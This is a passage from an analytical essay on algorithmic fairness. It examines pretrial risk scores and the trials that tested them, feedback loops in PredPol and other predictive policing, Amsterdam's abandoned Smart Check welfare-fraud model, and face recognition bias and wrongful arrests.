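The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm, with decisions that were both fairer and more accurate. Their experience and politics were similar to their colleagues', but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Angelova and colleagues surveyed the judges about what mattered when they decided whether to demand money bail. The weaker judges put far more importance on demographic facts such as race, and the better ones on mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford. The weaker judges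 also became stricter with low-risk people after a different defendant in one of their cases was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

This is the best evidence the defenders have. It comes from real decisions, unlike the New York bail simulation, and it suggests that human discretion can let prejudice back in. It also supports O'Neil a little, since a few judges made better decisions by using facts about a person's life that no formula had. But defendants can't choose their judges, and public pressure doesn't seem to improve decisions either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election followed advice to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, then returned to their usual rate, with little change in defendants' misconduct.

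### Two randomised trials

The most reliable way to measure a score's effect is to choose at random which cases receive one, and none of these studies could do that. A group based largely at Harvard has since done so with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA uses age and eight facts about a person's charges and criminal history. It uses no information about family, friends or neighbourhood, so it avoids O'Neil's main objection to the LSI-R. Each county sets a second formula that turns the score into a recommendation.

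Dane County, Wisconsin, agreed to a trial of the PSA partly because officials were worried about racial disparities. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court officials saw the PSA in a random half of first hearings. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that seeing the scores changed decisions somewhat. For instance, among people with the second-highest score for new crime, the share released without having to pay fell from 58 to 45 per cent. But 28 per cent of defendants in the group with scores committed new offences before their cases ended, against 27 per cent in the group without, a difference that could easily be chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't change either.

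Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations. The first is that the PSA was not good at telling risky people from safe ones in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. The second is that bail itself may have had little effect on defendants' behaviour. They estimate that a small cash bail would change the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of defendants. If that is right, even a perfect forecast could not have helped much.

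An analysis of part of the data is less favourable to the score. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) looked at 1,891 first arrests and found that seeing the PSA did not make decisions more accurate. It also estimated that if the county had simply followed the PSA, many more people would have been given cash bail unnecessarily, and that this effect was especially strong for non-white defendants. Some of the increase arose because the formula was stricter than the court, and a stricter rule will usually produce more false positives. In cases where the court did not see the scores, the formula recommended cash bail 36.5 per cent of the time and the court imposed it 25.2 per cent of the time. The county could have fixed that part of the problem by moving the cut-off.

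Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a language model in the judge's place, and it too did worse than the judge, though language models have improved greatly since then. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes that the trial's first analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), covered only one judge. That judge could easily have been like the good 10 per cent in Angelova's city.

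The newest results come from a larger trial that the same group ran in four Utah counties. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 first arrests from it. The judges made these decisions from paper files, without seeing the defendant or hearing a lawyer. Without the PSA, they released 18.3 per cent of people without cash bail, far fewer than the roughly 66 per cent for whom its formula would have recommended this. With the PSA, the share rose to 23.6 per cent. The paper's figures imply that about 16 per cent of people in the group without scores were rearrested within two years, compared with about 17 per cent in the group with them, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

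In Utah, using the score spared about one defendant in twenty from cash bail, with no clear increase in crime. In Dane County, following the same score would have meant more cash bail for people who didn't need it. The main reason is that the judges were different, and how harsh a score looks depends on how strict the judges already are.

### What the evidence does to each side's claim

O'Neil's strongest argument still holds, because it doesn't depend on how accurate the scores are. A court that lengthens a man's sentence because of his brother's record treats him unjustly, even if brothers' records predict crime very well. But the PSA shows that a score can be calculated without such information, so her argument applies to particular questionnaires rather than to scoring in general. Her claim that scores trap people in a loop of longer sentences and more crime has less support. Virginia's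 judges did lengthen some sentences because of a score, but Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that crime rose or fell as a result.

She was right that hardly anyone was checking the scores. ProPublica reports that two researchers reviewed 19 risk scores in 2013 and found that most had been tested for accuracy only once or twice in the United States, often by the people who had built them. The researchers found little or no American research on racial bias in the scores.

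The defenders of risk scores were right to criticize judges' decisions. The mid-Atlantic study shows that most judges would make fewer mistakes if they overruled the algorithm less often, and the evidence from Kentucky shows that judges' discretion can add a racial gap to a neutral recommendation. But the defenders also promised large benefits, which no court using the scores has yet produced. Judges in Kentucky and Virginia partly ignored the advice, and judges in Dane County followed it a little more, but this made no difference to outcomes there.

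Imai and colleagues think risk scores may measure the wrong thing. A score estimates what a defendant will do if released without conditions, but a judge needs to know how bail would change that. They divide defendants into four groups: those who would not offend either way, those who would offend only without bail, those who would offend either way, and those who would offend only with bail, perhaps because they lost a job in jail. A conventional score gives the second and third groups the same high number, although cash bail would protect the public only from the second. Imai and colleagues have not built a score that distinguishes the two. Until someone does, a court that demands money from everyone with a high score will be demanding it from many people whose bail does not protect the public.

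## Do police predictions create the evidence that confirms them?

A risk score in court relies on police records, and software can influence those records by directing where officers go. O'Neil argues that a program which forecasts crime from old records will send patrols to districts where police have already recorded a lot of it. With more officers there, police see and record more offences, and the new records seem to justify sending more patrols. Benjamin makes the same argument. If they are right, a forecast could look accurate for years in a district with no more crime than its neighbours.

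O'Neil worries most about minor offences, such as begging or using small amounts of drugs, which often go unrecorded unless an officer sees them. But a householder may report a burglary no matter where police are patrolling.

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police have recorded 60 incidents in the first and 40 in the second. A program sends the next 100 patrols to the district with more recorded incidents, and each patrol records one more. The totals are then 160 and 40, so the first district's share of the record rises from 60 to 80 per cent. If the program instead adds only incidents that residents report, and they report 50 in each district, the totals are 110 and 90. The first district's share falls to 55 per cent because the patrols no longer affect the record.

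Many police databases contain both incidents reported by residents and incidents found by patrols. If residents report 50 incidents in each district and the 100 patrols, all sent to the first district, add one each, the totals rise from 60 and 40 to 210 and 90. The first district's share is then 70 per cent, and repeating the process would bring it close to 75 per cent but no higher. Residents' reports therefore limit the feedback loop without removing it.

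The example also assumes that patrols discover crime but don't prevent any. If the sight of a police car deters thieves, sending patrols to a district could reduce the crime recorded there.

### How PredPol makes a forecast

PredPol was once the most widely used predictive policing program in the United States. Academics at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed it and released it in 2011. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes its method, which comes from the study of earthquakes. One earthquake makes others nearby more likely for a while, and burglars also tend to return to places where they have recently succeeded.

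The program divides a city into squares 150 metres across and calculates an expected number of crimes for each:

crimes per day = μ + θωe^(−ωt), with the second term added up over every earlier crime in the square

Here μ is the square's background rate, which the program estimates from the past year's records, and t is the number of days since an earlier crime. The average crime sets off θ further crimes, and ω determines how quickly the extra risk fades. Suppose μ is 0.02, θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1. Just after a burglary, the square's rate jumps from 0.02 to 0.05. A week later it is about 0.035, and after a month it is almost back to normal. The program ranks all the squares and marks the top 20 on a map for each patrol shift.

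The formula has no term for race or income, but it also has none for how often police were around to notice a crime. The risk that predictions will create their own evidence therefore depends heavily on which crimes a department counts. In the Los Angeles trials the program used burglary, car theft and theft from cars. The company advised departments to leave out offences that officers can choose to ignore, but The Markup (2021) found that some included them anyway. In Piscataway, New Jersey, the program made nearly 9,600 predictions of drug-related offences.

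### The loop in simulations

Kristian Lum, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), and William Isaac tested the method on drug crime in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They ran the published PredPol formula on Oakland police records from 2010 and 2011. They also used a national health survey and census data to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city. Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016) reports that West Oakland and the area near International Boulevard had about 200 times more recorded drug arrests than other places. Yet the survey suggested that drug use was spread across the city. According to HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*, the program would have sent officers almost exclusively to poorer, minority neighbourhoods.

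That result shows the program copying an existing bias. To study the loop, Lum and Isaac also assumed that officers would find additional crime wherever the program sent them. The program then recommended the same places more strongly. The simulation shows what happens if patrols add to recorded crime, but it can't show how much they add in practice.

PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, told Mic that the company avoided predicting drug crime because police can enforce drug laws selectively (*Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*). Lum and Isaac replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that they had chosen drug crime because health surveys provide an independent check, and that residents' crime reports are uneven too.

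They are right about the reports. Victims reported fewer than half of violent and property crimes in 2022, and an earlier federal study found that Black, Latino and poorer victims were more likely to report than white and richer ones. A forecast based on such reports would send too many patrols to poorer neighbourhoods. But the patrols would make this error grow only if they also changed how often people reported crime. MacDonald's answer is a good defence against the claim that predictions create a feedback loop, but a poor defence against the claim that they are biased.

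In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled how far a feedback loop could go. They imagined an urn with a red ball for each incident recorded in one district and a black ball for each incident recorded in another. Every day the police draw a ball, patrol the matching district and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of that colour. Suppose patrols find a crime on 10 per cent of visits to the red district and 11 per cent of visits to the black one. The two districts should get almost equal numbers of patrols, but each new black ball makes another visit to the black district more likely. Ensign and colleagues proved that the black district's share of patrols eventually approaches 100 per cent.

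This urn can take a very long time to reach its eventual outcome. If the black record grows by some factor, the red record grows by roughly that factor raised to the power of 10/11. If the two colours start level, the red record would have to grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion before nine patrols in ten went to the black district, which is more crimes than any police force will ever record.

But PredPol uses only recent records, and discarding older ones makes the loop much faster because they are more balanced and would slow it down. Ensign and colleagues ran a simulation with Oakland's figures for its two busiest areas, giving each ball a 1 per cent chance of being removed each day. Within 1,000 days, the simulation moved towards sending every patrol to the busier area, although estimated drug use would have justified sending only 56.7 per cent of patrols there. Giving residents' reports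 equal weight reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

They also proposed a correction. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but police make 90 per cent of their visits to the first and so find nine incidents there for every one in the second. If the program ignores 90 per cent of the incidents that patrols find in the first district and 10 per cent in the second, it counts 0.9 incidents in each. This requires data showing whether a patrol found each incident or a resident reported it.

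### The Los Angeles field trials

PredPol's developers tested the program on real patrols in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day a crime analyst and the program separately chose squares to patrol. A random draw decided which map officers received, and they didn't know there were two kinds. The trial covered 510 days.

Mohler and colleagues compared accuracy by testing each set of predictions on the days when officers were not given it. In Southwest division, the program's squares contained 4.7 per cent of the relevant crimes and the analyst's contained 2.1 per cent. Squares chosen at random would have contained about 1 per cent. The program therefore predicted more than twice the share of crimes that an experienced analyst did, but it still missed about 95 per cent.

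With an average amount of patrol time, crime fell by 7.4 per cent on days assigned to the program and 3.5 per cent on days assigned to the analysts. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler concede in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018) that these estimates are too imprecise to show that the program prevented more crime than the analysts did. Another reason for caution is that several of the researchers had a financial stake in PredPol.

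When officers in the trial's Southwest area did patrol the program's squares, the share of crimes recorded there was 3.9 per cent, down from 4.7. If patrols had been creating the evidence for the forecast, that share should have risen. The drop is small enough to be due to chance, but it does not support O'Neil's argument.

Brantingham and colleagues then compared arrests on days when police used the program's predictions with arrests on days when they used the analysts'. The proportions of Black, Latino and white people arrested did not differ significantly. Total arrests in the divisions were unchanged or slightly lower on the program's days. Inside the marked squares, there were roughly twice as many arrests on the program's days, but the program had picked squares with more crime, and arrests per crime were no higher.

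This result is reassuring only about the change from analysts to software. If officers already arrested too many Black and Latino people, the same bias would appear on both analyst days and software days. The researchers also had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest. The trial was badly suited to detecting a feedback loop that develops slowly, because the two kinds of day alternated in the same divisions and all the crime reports went into the same database.

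The software sent officers back to the same blocks much more persistently than the analyst did, which should worry O'Neil's opponents. In Southwest, 97 per cent of the program's squares appeared again the next day and 62 per cent were still there a month later, while only 27 per cent of the analyst's squares reappeared the next day. With burglary reports, this persistence may simply have made the software more accurate, but a department that counted drug arrests would have had the conditions for the feedback loop.

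### Where the predictions fell, and whether officers followed them

The Markup's 2021 investigation used 5.9 million crime predictions for 38 cities and counties, which Gizmodo staff had found on an unprotected server. In 32 of these places, the neighbourhoods with the most predictions had a higher share of Black or Latino residents than the place as a whole, while in only eight did they have a higher share of white residents. In Jacksonville, Texas, the program predicted 3,276 assaults at one public housing complex in 614 days. Police made 31 arrests there in that time, four of them for assault or domestic violence. The company said the department had received repeat predictions because it had set up too many shifts.

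MacDonald told The Markup that the program had no information about who lived in an area, and that places with more predictions were places where residents reported more crime. The map alone can't show whether he was right. A neighbourhood could get many predictions because it had more crime, because its residents called the police more often or because earlier patrols had added more records to the database. The last explanation can be true only if officers followed the predictions. In the 11 departments that supplied arrest records, arrests in the predicted areas were no more common on days with a prediction than on days without one.

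In Los Angeles, officers visited the squares, but usually only briefly. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) examined 24,247 visits in January 2019. About 74 per cent lasted less than a minute, and more than half lasted 30 seconds or less. The square with the most visits, 458, contained a police building. By then the department used PredPol only for car theft and theft from cars, and an officer driving past for 30 seconds is unlikely to discover many such thefts.

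Plainfield, New Jersey, is an even clearer case in which predictions could not have created the evidence to confirm them, because the police hardly used them. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared 23,631 predictions from 2018 with crime reports and found that fewer than 100, or under half a per cent, matched a reported crime. Captain David Guarino said the department hardly used the software, if at all, although the company's website quoted a former Plainfield sergeant who said he had trained more than 100 officers to patrol the areas it marked. The records support Guarino. Officers visited only 129 predicted locations, and officials said even those visits were coincidences.

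The half-a-per-cent figure makes the software look worse than it was. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) reports that the software made 80 predictions a day, while the town had 336 crimes of the predicted types in almost ten months, or little more than one a day. Even if every crime had matched a prediction, only about 1.4 per cent of predictions would have been right. The program anticipated 34 of the 336 crimes, or 10 per cent, which is a fairer measure of its accuracy. The Markup judged this slightly better than throwing darts at a map, and officers who knew the town might have done as well.

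### Why Los Angeles dropped PredPol, and what came next

The LAPD stopped using PredPol in April 2020. BuzzFeed News quotes a memo in which the police chief, Michel Moore, blamed the city's finances and the pandemic. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, which had campaigned against the software and organised a letter signed by 450 academics, claimed credit. Both explanations may be partly true. *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (The Next Web, 2020) reports that the department got the software free in 2019, but that Moore now expected it to cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The Office of the Inspector General had also warned against drawing strong conclusions about whether PredPol reduced crime, which made the software hard to defend when money was short. The department later published a guide to its approach under a gentler name, *Data-Informed, Community-Focused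 Policing* (2021).

PredPol, which had renamed itself Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. Its customers moved to SoundThinking, a company best known for detecting gunshots. SoundThinking hired Geolitica's engineers but said it hadn't bought the crime-prediction code. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, published in July 2026, finds that police have largely given up stand-alone forecasting programs. Prediction is now one feature of larger products that also handle patrol management, cameras and face recognition, which makes it harder for outsiders to test.

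The evidence on whether forecasting crime locations reduces crime is mixed. A randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful fall in property crime, while *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) found that patrols sent by an algorithm reduced serious property crime in a large American jurisdiction. The R Street Institute prefers risk terrain modelling, which identifies features of a place that attract crime. In Newark, New Jersey, it showed that many serious assaults happened in vacant lots, and local groups turned some of the lots into well-lit green spaces. Changes like this can't add to O'Neil's feedback loop, because they don't send more officers to record offences.

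Forecasts about individuals can also create a loop. Until 2019 the LAPD ran a programme called LASER, which gave people five points for belonging to a gang, five for being on parole or probation, and one for each "quality police contact" in the previous two years. Each area listed its 12 highest scorers, and officers received bulletins encouraging them to seek these people out. Another contact could then add a point to their score, although staff said a contact counted only if a gun was involved. Again the loop was probably weaker than the programme's design allowed, because the inspector general found that most people on the lists had few or no recorded contacts with police.

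Chicago's version gave more than 280,000 people a score high enough to attract police attention. An evaluation of its first list found that people on it were more likely to be arrested but no less likely to be shot. The city ended the programme in 2019. In Pasco County, Florida, deputies repeatedly visited people, including children, whom an algorithm had marked as likely offenders. The sheriff's office admitted in a 2024 settlement that this had violated residents' constitutional rights and agreed never to run such a programme again.

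Federal agencies are still pursuing predictive policing. A September 2026 post on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page quotes a 404 Media investigation, which found that Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and pass tips to local police. Officers then stop drivers whom they don't suspect of any specific crime. If the units learn only what officers find when they search these drivers, they won't know what searches of other drivers would have found, just as a lender doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

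In Britain, SPRITE+ Hub's *Policing and AI* lists predicting crime hotspots among the uses of AI that police are now piloting or applying. Kent Police had already tested PredPol's method in 2013, and it predicted crime more accurately than the force's analyst in both districts. The analyst chose map squares mainly by where known repeat offenders lived and worked. That was also a forecast about people, made without an algorithm, and it could produce the same loop if officers watched those people more closely than others.

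O'Neil's reasoning about the loop is therefore sound, but the size of the effect depends on which crimes a department counts and how officers use the map. The effect should be strongest where police feed their own drug arrests into a program and then patrol the squares it marks for hours, and weak where the program counts residents' reports of stolen cars and officers drive past in 30 seconds. Nobody has measured it in a working system. A force would first have to record whether each incident came from a resident or a patrol, which Plainfield's crime reports did not include.

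## Can redesign remove the bias, or should some systems not be built?

To correct for the feedback loop, a police force could discount incidents found by its own patrols, as Ensign and colleagues proposed. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition wanted Los Angeles to stop using the software altogether. Three of the four authors disagree in a similar way. O'Neil wants owners to test their models and repair them. Benjamin argues that repair can make an unjust practice run better, since a phone tracker that never misread a location would still keep the person carrying it under supervision. Broussard often prefers a solution without a computer, such as buying textbooks for schools.

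Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum argued in a 2018 essay that the effort to fix bias diverts attention from whether a system should exist at all. This could happen because a company can measure a gap between two groups, shrink it and announce the result, but it has no comparable way to show progress on the question of whether to build the system.

Balch (2024), in *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust*, calls the usual approach "algorithmic reformism" and argues that it ignores who controls the technology and profits from it. He thinks attempts to improve algorithms have largely failed. That is too sweeping, since the makers of the health-risk algorithm removed most of its bias in tests. But he has a point about purpose, because those makers could keep selling their tool, and few people object to its purpose of choosing patients for extra care.

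### Green's test

Ben Green, an applied mathematician at the University of Michigan, offers a way to decide such disputes case by case. In *Ben Green on Algorithmic Realism*, Green (2026) explains that his 2026 book *Algorithmic Realism* is based on the idea that data scientists should judge an algorithm by its effects once people are using it.

He came to this view through failures in his own work that no accuracy score would have revealed. Just after college he joined a team that built a model for Memphis, Tennessee, to predict which run-down properties needed investment. He told Hendrix (2026), in *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*, that the team struggled to get data on the city's houses, and that its web platform stopped working soon after the handover because Memphis had nobody to maintain it. The city also lacked the money to renovate or demolish the properties. Later, Green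 worked on an algorithm to help prevent shootings and found that police departments were using similar systems to arrest people at risk instead of supporting them.

In his slides for *Algorithmic Realism*, Green replaces the question "Is this algorithm fair?" with whether it reduces social and material inequality. That seems too demanding as a general rule, because a program that got ambulances to everyone two minutes sooner would be worth having even if it left inequality unchanged. His broader test of a system's effects is better, but nobody can observe those effects until someone has used the system on real people. The test also applies to a particular use of a model rather than to its formula, since the Memphis model might have done some good in a richer city.

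### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair fraud detector

Amsterdam tried harder than almost any other government to fix a model before relying on it. MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports reported on this in June 2025, and the Pulitzer Center carries the story as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and, if it looks suspicious, sends it to investigators. The investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the person's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworker's first check. Officials wanted it to flag fewer people and be right more often. They projected it would save €2.4 million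 a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

A Dutch national algorithm for finding childcare benefit fraud had contributed to a scandal in which the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, mostly migrants or migrants' children, and the government resigned over it in 2021. Amsterdam therefore chose a type of model whose workings people can follow. It used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and past benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The designers also tried to avoid proxies for these traits, such as postcodes. They consulted the city's data protection officer, academics and the consulting firm Deloitte, and let the journalists examine several versions of the model.

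The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that included welfare recipients, opposed it from the start. Its members persuaded the city to use fewer variables, but in March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. They argued that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everyone was disproportionate. Their distrust seems to be common. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports a study of benefit recipients in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in such systems only slightly and did not change people's basic rejection of them.

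### What the first tests found

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the people it flagged, who faced no consequences as a result. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

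"Wrongly flag" can mean several things here. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
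| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the last measure, which Northpointe used to defend COMPAS, the model was harder on Dutch applicants. Amsterdam chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. That is an odd choice for anyone who cares about innocent applicants, even though it sounds fair. The table implies that, by the city's own labels, 47 per cent of Dutch and 60 per cent of non-Dutch applicants deserved investigation. If the city had equalised its measure at 14 per cent, an innocent non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 35 per cent chance of being flagged, against 26 per cent for an innocent Dutch one.

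The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which governments rarely do. They were biased too, but in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted its training data, making some past cases count for more than others. Suppose the records hold 100 Western applicants, 40 of whom deserved investigation, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom did. If each of those 60 counts as 0.83 of a case and each of the other 40 non-Western applicants as 1.25, both totals come to about 50. The Western totals also come to about 50 if the 40 who deserved investigation count as 1.25 each and the other 60 as 0.83. In the weighted records, nationality is no longer linked to whether an applicant deserved investigation, so inputs that work mainly as proxies for nationality do less to improve the model's predictions.

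In tests, this removed most of the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. The model also seemed about 20 per cent more accurate than the caseworkers. But it had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and now they were at a greater disadvantage. The gap in the last row of the table grew too, as one would expect from Chouldechova's arithmetic.

Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist who studied such methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, has a more general objection. She told Cursor, in *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, that there are "a billion ways" to satisfy a rule such as selecting equal numbers of men and women. An employer could meet the rule by choosing the best men and random women, which would not serve its purpose.

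### The live pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. It was meant to flag fewer people than caseworkers had, but it flagged more, and it was no better at finding applications that deserved scrutiny. The bias had also changed direction. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

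The model flagged too many people because it was trained on people the city had already investigated, more than half of whom were labelled "investigation worthy". Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. A model trained on data with so many positive cases gives scores that are much too high when such cases are rare. If 7 per cent of real applicants deserved investigation, someone who just reached the model's cut-off of 0.56 would have only about a 9 per cent chance of deserving it, even if the model were otherwise perfect. The city could have dealt with this by raising the cut-off.

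The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, it would have wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often, but a gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance about one time in seven. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing. The Pulitzer Center quotes him as admitting that the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating.

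The published accounts also disagree about whether anyone besides the model reviewed applications during the pilot. According to the MIT Technology Review story, a human reviewed the same applications, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers. If Lighthouse is right, the city could measure the model's bias but couldn't tell whether caseworkers would have done better that summer.

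In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### What Amsterdam's failure proves

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally, thinks Smart Check was a bad idea that no toolkit could have fixed. He had warned before the pilot that equal treatment of migrants overall could hide unequal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain postcodes. He also doubts that officials should be allowed to judge citizens by data on other people's past behaviour. He asks why the city doesn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied.

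Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, draws nearly the opposite lesson. He says that by stopping, the city went back to a process it knew was biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why AI systems should have to meet a higher standard than people, when nobody had tried systematically to correct the caseworkers. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process and has postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council says her group had always called the existing system discriminatory as well, but she would not see this as an argument for the model.

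Groot Wassink was right to stop the pilot, but a better reason than bias was that the model led to more investigations without finding more errors per investigation. Such a model fails Green's test whichever group it favours. De Zwart's stronger claim, that no redesign could have worked, doesn't follow from one short pilot with a badly chosen cut-off. His point about hidden subgroups also applies to caseworkers, who may treat migrant women in some postcodes worse than others and leave no scores that would reveal it.

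The case gives Powles and Nissenbaum some support. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start, after officials had spent years on it. She thinks all the protocols obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified. But the Participation Council had asked exactly that question a year earlier, so officials were at fault for overruling an objection they had heard rather than for being distracted.

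Weerts is torn about whether governments should give up on such tools. Amnesty International thinks the Dutch government has failed so clearly that it might be better to stop. She partly agrees, but as an engineer she believes that careful work could succeed in some cases. She also asks whether success would be worth the cost. Amsterdam projected that it would be, because if the model worked, savings of €2.4 million a year would repay the project within three months.

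### Face recognition got better

Opponents of Smart Check could point to its results. The case against building face recognition is harder to make, because the technology has improved a great deal.

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. Error rates were as high as 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women but no higher than 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's standards body, tested face recognition, a different task in which a program checks whether two photographs show the same person. It found that most programs were more accurate for some groups than for others.

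Face recognition programs can miss a match between two pictures of one person or wrongly match two different people. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reports results from 2022 that compare each program's error rate for its worst-served group with its average across groups. The worst rate was usually less than twice the average for missed matches, but ranged from about six times to more than 300 times the average for false matches.

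Better photographs would not close the gap between groups in false matches. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that poor lighting causes many missed matches, but that false matches occur even with excellent photographs, because the program rates different people's faces as similar. One cause is training data with too few faces from some groups.

A police search makes false matches more likely because the program compares one face with a whole gallery of photographs. Suppose a program wrongly matches 3 in every 100,000 pairs of similar people in a typical group, and six times as many in the group it serves worst. Searching a gallery of 100,000 such people would produce about 3 false matches for someone in the first group and 18 for someone in the second. Real search systems often reduce these numbers with stricter cut-offs or other methods, but a search for someone in the second group still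 gives the police more innocent lookalikes to choose from.

Since then accuracy has kept improving. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French vendor, announced that it had come first in NIST's tests on police mugshots, which included a gallery of 12 million people. It also said that it had cut its errors in a test on visa and border photographs by more than 40 per cent from the year before, and that it ranked in the top tier for fairness in false positives. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* notes that in 2019 NIST had already found six suppliers with no detectable difference in false positives, including suppliers to the FBI. Both sources come from the industry, but they cite government tests. The results show that large gaps are not inevitable, though a police force benefits only if it buys one of the better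 programs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) finds that the gaps persist across the field and may be larger for surveillance pictures than for the posed photographs in most tests.

### Wrongful arrests

The same report counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026, mostly of Black people. By June, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* put the number at over a dozen. Both counts are small compared with the 2,878 arrests that New York's police made with the technology's help in their first five years of using it. But they include only mistakes that somebody discovered and made public, so the true number must be higher.

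The details of the cases suggest that a better program would have prevented only some of them. Police arrested Christopher Gatlin for an assault based on a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face, and he spent 17 months in jail. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when officers held her for 11 hours over a carjacking, although the suspect in the video was not pregnant. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* recounts that in July 2025 US marshals arrested a 50-year-old grandmother named Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was babysitting. She was wanted for bank fraud in North Dakota, where she had never been, and she lost her home while she was in jail. Lipps is white, so equal error rates across races would not have protected her. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) reports that her complaint alleges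 police had no other evidence.

Having an officer look at the match is a weak safeguard. The program searches thousands or millions of faces for the one most like the suspect's, so its wrong matches will often look like the suspect to a human as well. The check has to use a different kind of evidence, such as where the matched person was on the day of the crime.

ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Kentucky ruled in November 2026 that police may not arrest someone on an uncorroborated conclusion by AI. Police had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. According to Osorio's complaint, the department's policy already treated a face recognition match as only a lead. If so, the detective ignored a sensible rule.

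Some institutions have gone further than such rules. San Francisco barred its police and other city departments from using face recognition in 2019. In 2020, IBM gave up general-purpose face recognition, and Amazon paused police use of its product. Federal regulators banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using the technology in its shops. Rite Aid had put it mainly in non-white neighbourhoods. False matches had led its staff to confront customers and, in one case, to search an 11-year-old girl.

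### The objection that accuracy cannot answer

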